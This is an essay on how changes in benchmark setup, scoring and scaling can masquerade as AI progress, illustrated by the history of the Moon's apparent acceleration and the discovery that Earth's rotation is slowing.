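# Separating real AI progress from changes in the benchmark: the lesson of the Moon's apparent acceleration

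## What a benchmark score depends on besides the model

The Moon was slowing down in its orbit, but for about two centuries astronomers' records showed it gradually speeding up. Astronomers timed the Moon by the Earth's rotation, which was slowing proportionally faster than the Moon was.

People who measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) can make the same mistake. They compare AI models mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring answers. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a benchmark as datasets paired with a metric, and adds that a research community has to adopt the pairing as its common framework. Newer models tend to score higher than older ones, so a chart of scores against release dates slopes upward.

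The apparent trend is the change in published scores over time, whatever caused it. A benchmark's yardstick is everything besides the model that determines its score: the items, the answer key, the scorer, the test conditions and the reporting scale. Scores may rise because newer models do more under an unchanged yardstick, which is real gain, or because the yardstick has changed. If the same model would score differently this year than last year, the difference is yardstick drift.

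### From task to published number

A score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, depends on many choices besides the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported scores on it when releasing models. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, has stopped running new models on it. The top score in Vals AI's ranking was 97% on September 1, 2026.

The benchmark has 500 items. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, each comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the project's code to fix the problem. Three software developers checked each item for a clear description and fair tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, uses 484 of the 500 items because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines.

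A benchmark score also depends on the prompt. Epoch AI's prompt describes the problem and the available tools, and includes an instruction not to change the tests. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function and then fail because the original tests use the old name. Even simple benchmarks have no standard wording. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs for running GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and finds four different prompts, with default randomness settings ranging from 0 to 1.

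A language model on its own only produces text. To let it repair code, the tester wraps it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, prompts and repeated turns. Epoch AI's scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes one action at a time and receives the result before the next. Another tester might use a commercial product such as Claude Code. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking.

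The tester also decides how many attempts to allow and how to count them. A common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem in c of n recorded runs, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. A problem that a model solves in 4 of 10 runs counts as 40% under pass@1 and about 98% under pass@5, with no change in the model or the runs. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* notes that more randomness in the answers can lower pass@1 while raising pass@100. The computing budget also affects the score, because a model that uses it up is scored on whatever it has produced by then.

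A score also depends on the computing setup used to run the test. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history so that the model can't look up the human solution. On a different coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, engineers at Anthropic found that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. Their system killed a task as soon as it exceeded its allotted resources. The connection to the model can matter even more. On tau-bench, a customer-service test, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one.

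A program scores SWE-bench Verified by running the project's tests on the changed code. The tests can be wrong, and Epoch AI has estimated an error rate of 5–10% for the benchmark. Other benchmarks often use an AI model as the scorer, and the model's developer will eventually replace it. *ROSE* (2026), a method for grading database queries with an AI judge, includes the judge's name and release month with every score because a new judge can shift the results.

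Last, the tester averages over items and runs and picks a scale. Here the scale is the percentage of items solved, but it could also be a rating, a rank or an index that pools many benchmarks.

### One name, several yardsticks

Any of these steps can change while the benchmark keeps its name. The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* follows SWE-bench Verified through successive releases of Anthropic's Claude models. Its writer also wrote OpenAI's post on the benchmark's faults.

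| Release | How Anthropic ran SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 of the 500 items; command-line, file-editing and planning tools |
| Claude 4 | All 500 items; no planning tool; reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently the same set-up; average of 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning on; average of 25 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 runs |

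OpenAI reported results on 477 items. The essay treats nearly all such numbers as incomparable, which is right as a warning but doesn't separate minor changes from major ones. Averaging 25 runs instead of 5 makes a score less noisy without systematically raising or lowering it, whereas turning reasoning on can change what the model does on every item.

Independent testers also change how they run and score benchmarks. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI raised the version number, re-tested key models and removed the older results from its default chart. If it had kept adding points to the old line, readers would have seen a jump that no new model had caused. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of AI models on Australian clinical policy, had six releases between July and October 2026.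 Three of them changed how some items were scored, and the release notes list which versions can be compared.

Whether a better scaffold counts as progress depends on the question. Someone who buys a coding assistant gets the model and the scaffold together and benefits from improvements in either. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, compare measuring the model alone to running an engine on a test bench, and measuring it with its scaffold to timing a Formula 1 lap. In their comparison, both measurements are valid, but a faster lap does not prove a better engine. Real gain, as defined above, means improvement in the model itself. A setting such as reasoning effort could be counted as part of the model or part of the setup around it, so the tester has to choose one and apply it consistently.

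### Scoring, scaling and composition

Changes to the yardstick fall into three groups.

Besides the model, a benchmark score depends on the scorer, the answer key and the test conditions (prompt, scaffold, tools, attempts, budget and machines). For example, in *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), Styles and Miller corrected faults in WorkBench, a set of 690 simulated office tasks they had helped to create two years earlier. The old scorer had, for instance, rejected a correct chart because its file name ended in a different date. They then ran GPT-4 on both versions, and it scored 49% on the old one and 57% on the new one. Since the model was the same, the eight-point gain came from the changes to the benchmark.

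A benchmark score depends partly on scaling, which is how results are converted into the reported number. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average model there gained 245 points on Elo, a rating scale from chess. That gain is equivalent to an expected score of about 78% for a later model against an earlier one. Equal Elo gains don't always add the same amount to the expected score. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, or 91%, and doubling the lead to 800 points adds only another 8 percentage points. A chart that switched from one scale to the other partway would therefore change slope at the switch.

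Composition, the choice of items, can matter very little. Dropping Epoch AI's 16 troublesome items from SWE-bench Verified would move GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Composition can matter a great deal when the choice depends on how particular models did. Wohnig and colleagues give an extreme case in which two models each solve half of a large pool of tasks, and someone builds a test only from tasks that model A solves and model B fails. A then scores 100% and B scores zero, though they are equally able. Wohnig and colleagues see a milder form of this in Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level question set. By their account, its organizers kept only items that five chosen models had failed, which gives those five a handicap that later models do not share.

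### Drift, bias and noise

Scores can be wrong even when the trend between them is right. Suppose models truly solve 40% of a set of tasks in one year and 60% in the next. A scorer with a constant bias that takes five points off every score will show 35% and 55%, and the gain is still 20 points. If someone repairs the scorer between the two years, the scores will be 35% and 60%, a gain of 25 points, five of which come from the repair. This change in bias over time is drift, and here it makes the trend less accurate even though the second year's score is more accurate.

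Climate scientists had this problem with satellites, which have to detect temperature trends as small as 0.1°C per decade. *Satellite Instrument Calibration for Measuring Global Climate Change* (Ohring, Wielicki and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes accuracy, which is how close a measurement is to the truth, from stability, which is how constant that accuracy stays over time. Understanding how the climate works requires excellent accuracy, but detecting a trend depends more on stability, which, according to the paper, is easier to build into an instrument.

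A constant bias preserves comparisons between years only on the scale where it is constant. In the example, it leaves the difference between the years unchanged but moves the ratio from 1.5 to 1.57. A fault that never changes can also lower some models' scores more than others. If 5% of items have a wrong answer key, and correct answers to them always fail, then a model that truly solves 40% scores 38%, while one that solves 95% scores about 90%. Each model would get the same score again next year, but the curve is still too flat.

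A harmless bias also turns into drift when a chart joins two testers' results. In October 2024 Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55%, give or take 3, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings. Either series might show a sound trend by itself, but a line that began with Epoch AI's scores and ended with Anthropic's would gain about ten points at the join.

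Noise is the scatter that appears when someone repeats a measurement without deliberately changing anything. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and randomness settings with one model on GPQA Diamond, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. The test has only 198 questions, which implies a standard error of roughly three points for a score near 77%. More runs and more questions reduce noise but not drift, and a large sample can make a drifting trend look very precise.

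Metrologists, who study measurement, have formal versions of these terms. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *instrumental drift* as a "continuous or incremental change over time in indication" that comes from the instrument itself, and *bias* as an estimate of systematic error. Yardstick drift is somewhat broader than instrumental drift, which excludes changes in recognized outside influences on a reading. Test conditions are such influences, but this report counts them as part of the yardstick.

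To see drift directly, a tester needs to measure the same frozen model again later. A frozen model is a version whose weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. Chen and colleagues accept a model as frozen if the vendor publishes it as a dated, unchanging version or if its weights are public as a single fixed file. They exclude 23 of the 129 model names on Chatbot Arena because the vendor or the website could put a different model behind the same name. Even with frozen weights, a company can add new hidden instructions or shorten the limit on answers, so Chen and colleagues also check whether the length of each model's answers shifted over time.

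### Why the slope matters

Many conclusions drawn from benchmarks depend on how fast scores rise. A constant error of three points puts a four-year forecast off by three points, but a drift of three points a year, mistaken for progress and extrapolated, puts it off by twelve.

The best-known curve comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models and charts the length of the tasks they can complete. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes how investors and researchers study the chart for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down. According to the article, that length doubled roughly every seven months at first and every three to four months more recently. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the length by about 11, and doubling every four months multiplies it by 64. METR (2026) cautions that different reasonable ways of extending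 its set of tasks could produce quite different trends.

Safety rules can also depend on a slope. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Version 3.1 clarified that doubling refers to the growth of overall capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for such a change by pooling hundreds of benchmarks into one index and dividing the recent slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the earlier period ended, and Anthropic named the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, and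 it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not continue the upward bend. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.7 was about 1 index point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also treats a lack of acceleration in the index as good evidence that AI is not yet speeding up AI research. Drift can undermine this inference too. If the measure became harsher just as models began to improve faster, the two changes could cancel out, and the curve would look as steady as before.

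## The Moon's apparent acceleration and the explanation that covered half of it

The Moon seemed to be speeding up, but far too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime. Astronomers inferred the change by comparing their own observations with eclipses recorded up to 2,400 years earlier. They called it a secular acceleration, meaning a slow, steady change in a body's average orbital speed, unlike the periodic changes that cancel out over months or years.

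### What an eclipse record fixes

A lunar eclipse happens when the Moon is directly opposite the Sun. Astronomers could calculate the Sun's position on any past date, so the time of an eclipse gave them the Moon's position. They compared this with the position they got by running modern tables of the Moon's motion backwards. The Moon moves about 30 arcminutes (half a degree) an hour relative to the Sun, so an eclipse time accurate to the nearest hour places the Moon to within about 30 arcminutes.

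Edmond Halley wrote in 1695, at the end of a paper on the ruins of Palmyra, that he thought he could show the Moon was accelerating, but couldn't say by how much. Ancient observers had recorded local time, and to convert it he needed accurate longitudes for Baghdad, Aleppo and Alexandria, so he asked travellers and merchants to time lunar eclipses there.

Isaac Newton mentioned the discovery in the 1713 edition of his *Principia*. MathPages' *Laplace on the Speed of Gravity* points out that he described the Moon's motion as accelerating compared with the daily motion of the Earth. That wording leaves open the possibility that the Earth's rotation was slowing. Newton dropped the sentence from the next edition.

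Dunthorne made the first estimate in *A Letter from the Rev. Mr. Richard Dunthorne* (1749). He found most of the ancient eclipse reports too vague to use, but a few were detailed enough. In December 313 BC, for example, observers at Babylon saw the Moon set while it was partly eclipsed. According to Dunthorne's tables, the Moon should have set more than an hour before the eclipse began. He concluded that the Moon had been 40 to 50 arcminutes further along its path than the tables implied. The astronomer Ibn Yunus had recorded the Sun's height at the start and end of two solar eclipses at Cairo, in 977 and 978. Dunthorne used these heights to work out the times, and found that the Moon had been about 8 arcminutes behind its position in the tables.

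A simple error in the tables' value for the Moon's speed could not explain both results. The Moon had travelled less far since 313 BC than the tables implied, but farther since 977, so it must have moved more slowly in the earlier centuries than in the later ones.

Dunthorne assumed that the acceleration was uniform, because his records were too poor to prove otherwise. Under a uniform acceleration, the Moon's lead over a body moving at constant speed grows with the square of the time, because both the extra speed and the time over which it has acted keep increasing. Dunthorne estimated a lead of 10 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) after one century. By the arithmetic in MathPages, the lead is then 40 arcseconds after two centuries and 90 after three. After 24 centuries it reaches 5,760 arcseconds, about three times the Moon's apparent width.

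Dunthorne assumed that his tables were right for the years 700 and 1700. The expected gap in any other year is then 10 arcseconds times the number of centuries between that year and 700, times the number between that year and 1700. For 700 BC, that gives 10 × 14 × 24 = 3,360 arcseconds, or the 56 arcminutes he printed. The table below compares the expected gaps with those from his eclipses.

| Eclipse | Moon's position relative to the tables, from the record | From the 10-arcsecond curve |
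|---|---|---|
| Babylon, 721 BC | At most a little over 50 arcminutes ahead | About 57 ahead |
| Babylon, 313 BC | 40 to 50 ahead | About 34 ahead |
| Alexandria, 201 BC | Nearly 20 ahead | About 28 ahead |
| Alexandria, AD 364 | About 4 ahead | About 7 ahead |
| Cairo, 977 and 978 | About 8 behind | About 3 behind |

The curve has the right shape, but it misses individual eclipses by 3 to 16 arcminutes. Other astronomers got different values. Tobias Mayer first found 6.7 arcseconds and later raised his figure to 9, and Jérôme Lalande found nearly 10. The Royal Astronomical Society's obituary of the astronomer John Couch Adams, reproduced on the history website MacTutor, attributes these differences to the choice of eclipses, which were inconsistent with one another.

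### Laplace's explanation

Theorists struggled to find a cause. The French Academy offered prizes for an explanation from 1762. Charles Bossut won the first by proposing that space is filled with a thin medium, whose drag would make the Moon drop into a lower, faster orbit. Leonhard Euler concluded in 1770 that gravity could not account for the acceleration, and later he too turned to a resisting medium. Joseph-Louis Lagrange also failed to find a gravitational cause. In 1774 he objected that a medium would make Saturn speed up, while Saturn seemed to be slowing down, and he doubted whether the Moon's acceleration was real, since the eclipse reports it rested on were so old.

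Pierre-Simon Laplace at first suggested that gravity takes time to travel, at millions of times the speed of light. Then, while working on the moons of Jupiter, he noticed that a slow change in the shape of Jupiter's orbit would alter the moons' average speeds. He applied the idea to our Moon and announced the result in November 1787.

His mechanism starts with the pull of the other planets, which is gradually making the Earth's orbit rounder. The orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle, is falling, while its mean distance from the Sun stays the same.

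The Sun pulls on the Earth and the Moon unequally, which on average slightly weakens the Earth's hold on the Moon. This disturbance falls off with the cube of the Sun's distance. Because the Earth's orbit is eccentric, the closer part of the year adds more disturbance than the farther part takes away. The yearly average is proportional to about 1 + (3/2)e², where e is the orbit's eccentricity. As e falls, so does the average disturbance, and the Earth's hold on the Moon strengthens.

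The Moon then moves in a slightly smaller orbit at a higher speed. If the net pull at a given distance rises by a small fraction, the Moon's distance shrinks by the same fraction and its angular speed rises by twice that fraction. This assumes that the Moon still sweeps out the same area around the Earth in a given time.

Laplace's figure was 10.18 arcseconds, close to Dunthorne's 10 and Lalande's nearly 10. It came from only the first term of a long series. According to Puiseux, in *Sur l'accélération séculaire du mouvement de la Lune* (1879), the figure agreed so well with observation that Laplace saw no need to check whether further terms would change the result. Lagrange might have made the discovery first. He had published suitable formulas in 1783, but he tried them on Jupiter and Saturn, got negligible effects, and wrongly assumed the effects would be negligible elsewhere.

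Other mathematicians eventually calculated more terms. At Laplace's urging, the Academy made the Moon's motion the subject of its 1820 prize. Giovanni Plana carried the series to 28 terms and got 10.58 arcseconds. The Baron de Damoiseau, who worked numerically, got 10.72. These results seemed to confirm Laplace's, but both men had followed his basic approach and so shared its assumptions.

### What Adams found

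Adams, who had predicted the position of Neptune, reopened the question in 1853 with *On the Secular Variation of the Moon's Mean Motion*, which called Laplace's explanation "essentially incomplete" because of its assumption about areas.

Part of the Sun's disturbance acts along the Moon's path, speeding it up in some parts of the month and slowing it down in others. If the Earth's orbit kept the same shape, these effects would cancel, and the Moon would sweep out area at the same average rate. But the eccentricity of the Earth's orbit keeps falling during the month, so the forces just before the Moon passes between the Earth and the Sun don't quite match those just after. This makes the Moon's orbit slightly lopsided, so the effects don't fully cancel. The tiny remainder builds up every month and changes the rate at which the Moon sweeps out area.

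According to Puiseux, Plana and Damoiseau's mistake was to treat the eccentricity of the Earth's orbit as constant while solving their equations and to let it vary only afterwards. This shortcut is harmless for the first term, the only one Laplace had calculated, but it gives wrong answers for the later ones.

The size of the correction surprised people because the later terms look negligible. Let m be the Sun's average speed around the sky divided by the Moon's, which is about 0.075. The acceleration is proportional to a series that begins

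(3/2)m² − c·m⁴

Plana's value for c was 2187/128, or about 17. Adams found 3771/64, or about 59. Although m⁴ is nearly 180 times smaller than m², c is large enough to make the second term significant. With Plana's value the second term cancels about 6% of the first, and with Adams's value it cancels about 22%.

In 1853 Adams put the main part of the correction at 1.66 arcseconds and thought the complete correction would probably be similar. It turned out to be almost three times as large. In January 1859, after working out further terms, he gave the total acceleration as about 5.70 arcseconds, little more than half of Plana's figure.

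### The dispute

Adams's paper attracted little notice at first. In 1856 Plana admitted the mistake and derived Adams's result from his own equations. He soon changed his mind, threw out some of the new terms, and got a result that matched neither his original value nor Adams's.

In January 1859 the French astronomer Charles-Eugène Delaunay reached Adams's second term by a different method. By April he had calculated 42 terms and found a total of 6.11 arcseconds. A month later the Count de Pontécoulant, who had written his own lunar theory, attacked the new terms. He denied that they were real and called the mathematics behind them trickery. He also objected that Adams's result would "call in question what was regarded as settled" and cast doubt on one of Laplace's finest discoveries.

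The 1857 tables of the Moon by the German astronomer Peter Andreas Hansen posed a more serious difficulty. They were the best available, and they used an acceleration of 12.18 arcseconds. Ancient reports of total solar eclipses also seemed to support a high value. Such eclipses are so rare at any one place that even a rough date and location can be enough to identify the one in a report. Using Hansen's tables, George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, found that about 13 arcseconds fitted the reports best.

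Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led to the discovery of Neptune, argued in 1860 that an astronomer's theory must above all match the observations. He was sure that Hansen was right, because Hansen's theory matched them and Delaunay's formulas could not.

The argument had some force, because agreement with an independent measurement is usually a reason to trust a calculation. But the inference works only if the calculation includes every cause that matters. As Puiseux notes, anyone using the agreement against Adams first had to show that nothing else could alter the Moon's average motion, and nobody had done so.

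Hansen's success was also weaker evidence than it seemed. His tables would have agreed with modern observations even with a different acceleration, because the effect becomes large only over many centuries. It was also unclear whether his figure came from theory. He had published 11.93 in 1842 and 11.47 in 1847, and Adams's obituary on MacTutor questions how far any of his values were theoretical. They were hard to check because Hansen put numbers into his equations early, after which nobody could trace the calculation (Wilson 2010, *The Hill–Brown Theory of the Moon's Motion*).

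Adams replied to his critics in April 1860. He had obtained his result by two methods before publishing it and by a third since. John Lubbock confirmed it with his own formulas, and Cayley's *On the Secular Acceleration of the Moon's Mean Motion* (1862) reached exactly the same result by another new method. Plana conceded again, this time for good. Pontécoulant kept up his attacks but eventually gave up Plana's value for one of his own, which differed from everyone else's.

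In a letter to the president of the Royal Astronomical Society, Hansen accepted Adams's analysis and traced the disagreement to a quantity he had wrongly held constant. He still preferred a figure of about 12 arcseconds because it fitted the observations best. This was reasonable, since Hansen could still be right about the acceleration astronomers observed even though Adams was right about how much the changing orbit produces.

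The mistake was easy to repeat. In 1880 Airy published a calculation that gave 10.15 arcseconds. Adams pointed out that Airy had left out certain terms, which had reduced the method to Laplace's first term. With those terms included, Airy got 5.48 arcseconds.

Delaunay had argued all along that observations could not settle a question of pure mathematics. If the corrected theory explained only part of the observed acceleration, some other physical cause had to explain the rest. In *Closing the Loop*, Smith sees this as the usual pattern in research on gravity. He says astronomers compared calculation with observation mainly to find out whether other forces were at work, and the discrepancies became more valuable evidence than agreement could have been.

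### A slowing clock

Astronomers measured time by the Earth's rotation, so looking for another cause meant questioning whether that rotation was steady. Few things seemed more dependable, and the Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1860 described the sidereal day, one turn of the Earth relative to the stars, as "absolutely unalterable in all ages". Laplace had noticed that even a slight slowing of the rotation would make the Moon seem to speed up, but no one then knew of anything that could slow the Earth.

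In the 1860s Delaunay and the American scientist William Ferrel independently proposed the tides as the cause. The Moon's gravity raises bulges of water on the near and far sides of the Earth. The Earth turns faster than the Moon orbits, and friction drags the bulges forward, so high tide comes after the Moon has passed overhead. The Moon pulls the nearer bulge back more strongly than it pulls the farther one forward, which slightly slows the Earth's rotation.

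As the day gets longer, the Moon covers more of its orbit each day, even if its true speed is constant. Suppose, for illustration, that the day lengthened steadily by a hundredth of a second over 2,000 years. Days in that period would be shorter than today's by an average of 0.005 seconds. Over about 730,000 days this adds up to about an hour, in which the Moon moves about half a degree. An astronomer who assumed that every day had been as long as today's would run the Moon back an hour too far and conclude that it used to move more slowly. This error grows with the square of the time, as the effect of a real acceleration does, so the shape of the curve could not show whether the Moon's speed or the length of the day was changing.

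Hansen and Airy both accepted that tides might account for the disagreement. Proctor, in a book on the Moon, reported that astronomers suspected part of the acceleration was "only apparent". Tidal braking explained the direction of the missing effect, but Puiseux admitted in 1879 that calculating its size, even roughly, was much harder. According to Wilson, conclusive evidence that the Earth's rotation was slowing came in 1939.

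Laplace had identified a real cause, but he and his successors calculated its effect as nearly twice its true size. It therefore seemed to explain the whole acceleration and gave nobody a reason to suspect the clock. A real cause can hide a second one when people overestimate its effect and the result happens to match the observations.

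## How astronomers established that the clock was changing

To tell a speeding Moon from a slowing Earth, astronomers had to time other bodies by the same clock.

### The proportionality test

If the Earth has fallen ten seconds behind a perfect clock, an astronomer who takes the time from its rotation makes every observation ten seconds later than he thinks. He therefore finds each body too far along its path by the distance it covers in ten seconds, which is about 5.5 arcseconds for the Moon, 1.7 for Mercury and 0.4 for the Sun. (Astronomers speak of the Sun's motion, although it is the Earth that moves.) Because the error in time is the same for every body, the error in angle is proportional to the body's mean motion, which is its average angular speed around its orbit.

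A steadily slowing clock makes every body seem to accelerate. Robert R. Newton explains in *The Secular Acceleration of the Earth's Spin* that as days get longer, the Sun completes its yearly circuit in fewer of them.

If an unknown force were really pushing the Moon ahead of its predicted positions, there would be no reason for Mercury to run ahead of its own at the same dates and by just under a third as much.

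Besides the steady trend, the Moon departed from Hansen's tables in a way that the American astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed in the 1870s but never managed to explain. Ernest Brown published a much better theory of the Moon in 1919, with more than 1,400 terms for the effects of gravity, but the discrepancy remained. To match the observations, he had to add a slow wave of almost 11 arcseconds with no known cause. According to Smith, Brown asked whether the Earth's rotation was fluctuating or some other force was acting on the Moon.

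Spencer Jones, Britain's Astronomer Royal, settled the question in *The Rotation of the Earth, and the Secular Accelerations of the Sun* (1939). He had records of the Moon's irregularities since 1681, positions of the Sun since 1750 and Venus since the 1830s, and 27 transits of Mercury across the face of the Sun from 1677 to 1927. He calculated how far the Moon should have been from its expected place if a clock error had caused the discrepancies in the positions of the Sun, Venus and Mercury. The table gives some of his results in arcseconds.

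| Date | Moon, as observed | Inferred from the Sun | Inferred from Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1790 | +15 | +15 | +14 |
| 1820 to 1823 | +10 | +1 | +9 |
| About 1881 | −11 | −12 | −11 |
| About 1908 | −13 | −14 | −13 |
| About 1927 | −12 | −11 | −13 |

The Sun's figure for 1820 is far off, but the Moon moves 13.37 times as fast as the Sun, so the conversion turns an error of half an arcsecond in the Sun's position into one of nearly seven. Otherwise the figures for the three bodies rise and fall together over more than a century. It is hard to think of a force that would shift all three in proportion to their speeds.

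Earlier versions of the test had worked less well. Spencer Jones used Q for the ratio of the other bodies' fluctuations to the size implied by the Moon's fluctuations, so Q should be 1 if the clock was in error. The Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter had found 1.25 in 1927, and Spencer Jones had found 1.19 in 1932. De Sitter suggested sudden, very large changes in tidal friction, an explanation Spencer Jones considered artificial.

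Spencer Jones suspected the measurements of the Sun. Both studies had used its right ascension, or east–west position, which observers found by timing the Sun as it crossed a line in the telescope. Their results depended on who was observing and how. Over the years observers had gone from judging the moment against the beats of a clock, to tapping a key, to following the Sun with a moving wire, and each switch could put a step into the record. So he turned to declination, the Sun's north–south position. Declinations gave less precise results over short periods but were more stable over long ones. With them Q came to 1.025, with a probable error of about 0.033. (A probable error gives a range with an even chance of containing the true value.)

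He also published the result with the right ascensions included, which was 1.062, less than two probable errors from 1. This weakens the possible objection that he had left out the data that disagreed.

The steady part of the trend also passed the test, though on thinner evidence. Observations of the Sun alone showed an unexplained gain of 1.14 ± 0.11 arcseconds after one century, growing with the square of the time. Mercury's transits, scaled down to the Sun's speed, gave 1.24 ± 0.04. However, the eight May transits alone gave only 0.83 ± 0.14, and the record for Venus was too short to help. The evidence for the steady trend therefore comes mostly from the Sun and the 19 Mercury transits in November.

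### The three parts of the Moon's trend

Spencer Jones adopted 1.23 arcseconds for the Sun's apparent acceleration from all his data. The same clock error should make the Moon appear to accelerate 13.37 times as much, or about 16.4 arcseconds. But de Sitter's analysis of ancient eclipses gave only 5.22 arcseconds after subtracting the effect of the Earth's changing orbit. This was 11.2 arcseconds less than the clock error alone would produce, so the Moon must really have been slowing down.

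*The Secular Accelerations of the Moon's Orbital Motion and the Earth's Rotation* (Morrison, 1972) shows how to remove clock error from the Moon's discrepancy on a given date by subtracting 13.37 times the Sun's discrepancy on the same date. Any such error, steady or irregular, contributes 13.37 times as much to the Moon's discrepancy as to the Sun's, so it cancels. Fitting a parabola to the remainder gives the Moon's own change.

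The tides that slow the Earth's rotation also slow the Moon. The nearer tidal bulge runs ahead of the Moon and pulls it forward. This lifts the Moon into a wider orbit, where it moves more slowly.

The Moon's apparent acceleration is the sum of three parts. The modern values below, like Dunthorne's 10 arcseconds, are coefficients of time squared, which give the number of arcseconds the Moon gains after one century. Papers today usually give the acceleration itself, which is twice as large because a body under a steady acceleration *a* gains ½*at*² in time *t*.

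| Cause | Arcseconds, multiplied by centuries squared |
|---|---|
| The Earth's orbit becoming rounder (Laplace's cause, with Adams's correction) | about +6 |
| Tides slowing the Moon | about −13 |
| The slowing clock | about +17 |
| Apparent total | about +10 |

The clock's share of the apparent acceleration comes from the length of the day, which grows by about 1.7 milliseconds a century. Over one century, the days average about 0.86 milliseconds longer than at the start, which adds up to 31 seconds over 36,525 days. The Moon moves 0.549 arcseconds per second, so it moves 17 arcseconds in those 31 seconds.

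Without the clock error, the sum is 6 − 13, or −7, so the Moon is falling behind as measured by a perfect clock.

After Adams's correction, about 4 of the 10 arcseconds remained unexplained. Someone who attributed all 4 to the clock would have put its error at about 7 seconds after a century, less than a quarter of the real figure. The remainder was small only because two much larger tidal effects, +17 and −13 arcseconds, mostly cancelled.

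The 31 seconds also lead to predictions for the other bodies.

| Body | Arcseconds moved per second | Predicted coefficient from the clock error | Spencer Jones's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.041 | 1.3 | 1.14 ± 0.11 |
| Mercury | 0.170 | 5.3 | 5.1 ± 0.2 |

The Mercury measurement is the 1.24 from its transits, multiplied by 4.15 to convert it back to Mercury's own speed. The agreement is good but a little lucky, because the 31 seconds is an average over some 2,700 years, while Spencer Jones's data cover about 250, during which the Earth's rotation varied irregularly.

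His conclusion that tidal friction had recently been weaker than its average over two thousand years has not lasted. He saw "no escape from the conclusion" because ancient eclipses seemed to require 1.80 arcseconds for the Sun, well above his 1.23. Stephenson, Morrison and Hohenkerk (2016), in *Measurement of the Earth's rotation*, consider it well established that the friction has not changed significantly over the past few millennia.

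### From the Earth to the planets to the atom

If the Earth was a poor clock, astronomers could use the orbits of other bodies instead. In 1948 Gerald Clemence, an American astronomer, used Spencer Jones's results to propose a new time scale, and the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1952 as ephemeris time. (An ephemeris is a table of predicted positions.)

Newcomb had published a formula for the Sun's position at any time, but observations no longer fitted it when astronomers measured time by the Earth's rotation. Clemence kept the formula and redefined time to fit it. To find this new time, called ephemeris time, an astronomer observes where the Sun is and calculates when the formula puts it there.

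In practice astronomers mostly observed the Moon, because its faster motion allows a more precise reading. They first had to calibrate it against the Sun, which required knowing how quickly the tides were slowing the Moon. They used Spencer Jones's results, from which Clemence had derived a coefficient of −11.22.

Atomic clocks became available in 1955. They count the oscillations of radiation that caesium atoms absorb, so they depend on neither the Earth's rotation nor any orbit. By 1958 physicists and astronomers had compared them with the Moon's motion and counted 9,192,631,770 oscillations in a second of ephemeris time. That number has defined the second since 1967.

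### How a new clock can absorb the trend

Van Flandern (1970), in *The Secular Acceleration of the Moon*, points out that astronomers could not detect a steady error in the Moon's predicted motion as long as they took ephemeris time from the Moon, because the time scale "completely absorbed" the error.

The tables assumed that tides would set the Moon back by 11.2 arcseconds in a century, but the modern value is about 12.9, so the Moon would be 1.7 arcseconds behind its predicted place. An astronomer who read the time from the Moon would get a time 3.1 seconds too early. The Moon would agree perfectly with its tables for that time, however often he repeated the observation. Only another clock or another body could expose the mistake. Mercury, for example, would be about half an arcsecond ahead of its tables for the same faulty time.

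Atomic time let Van Flandern look for such an error. He analysed about 7,000 occultations, in which the Moon passes in front of a star, from 1950 to 1969, using atomic time for those since 1955. He found a further slowing of 15 arcseconds beyond the assumed 11, for a total coefficient of −26 ± 2. This is twice today's value of about −13. (Today's acceleration also happens to be about −26, but that is the doubled quantity.)

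The measurement was delicate because, over 14 years, the extra slowing Van Flandern was looking for would move the Moon by less than a tenth of an arcsecond. He tested several possible sources of error, including observers' reaction times, and widened his range to between −18 and −34. The modern figure still falls outside that range. He was right that a Moon-based clock would hide an error in the Moon's motion, but he greatly overestimated the error.

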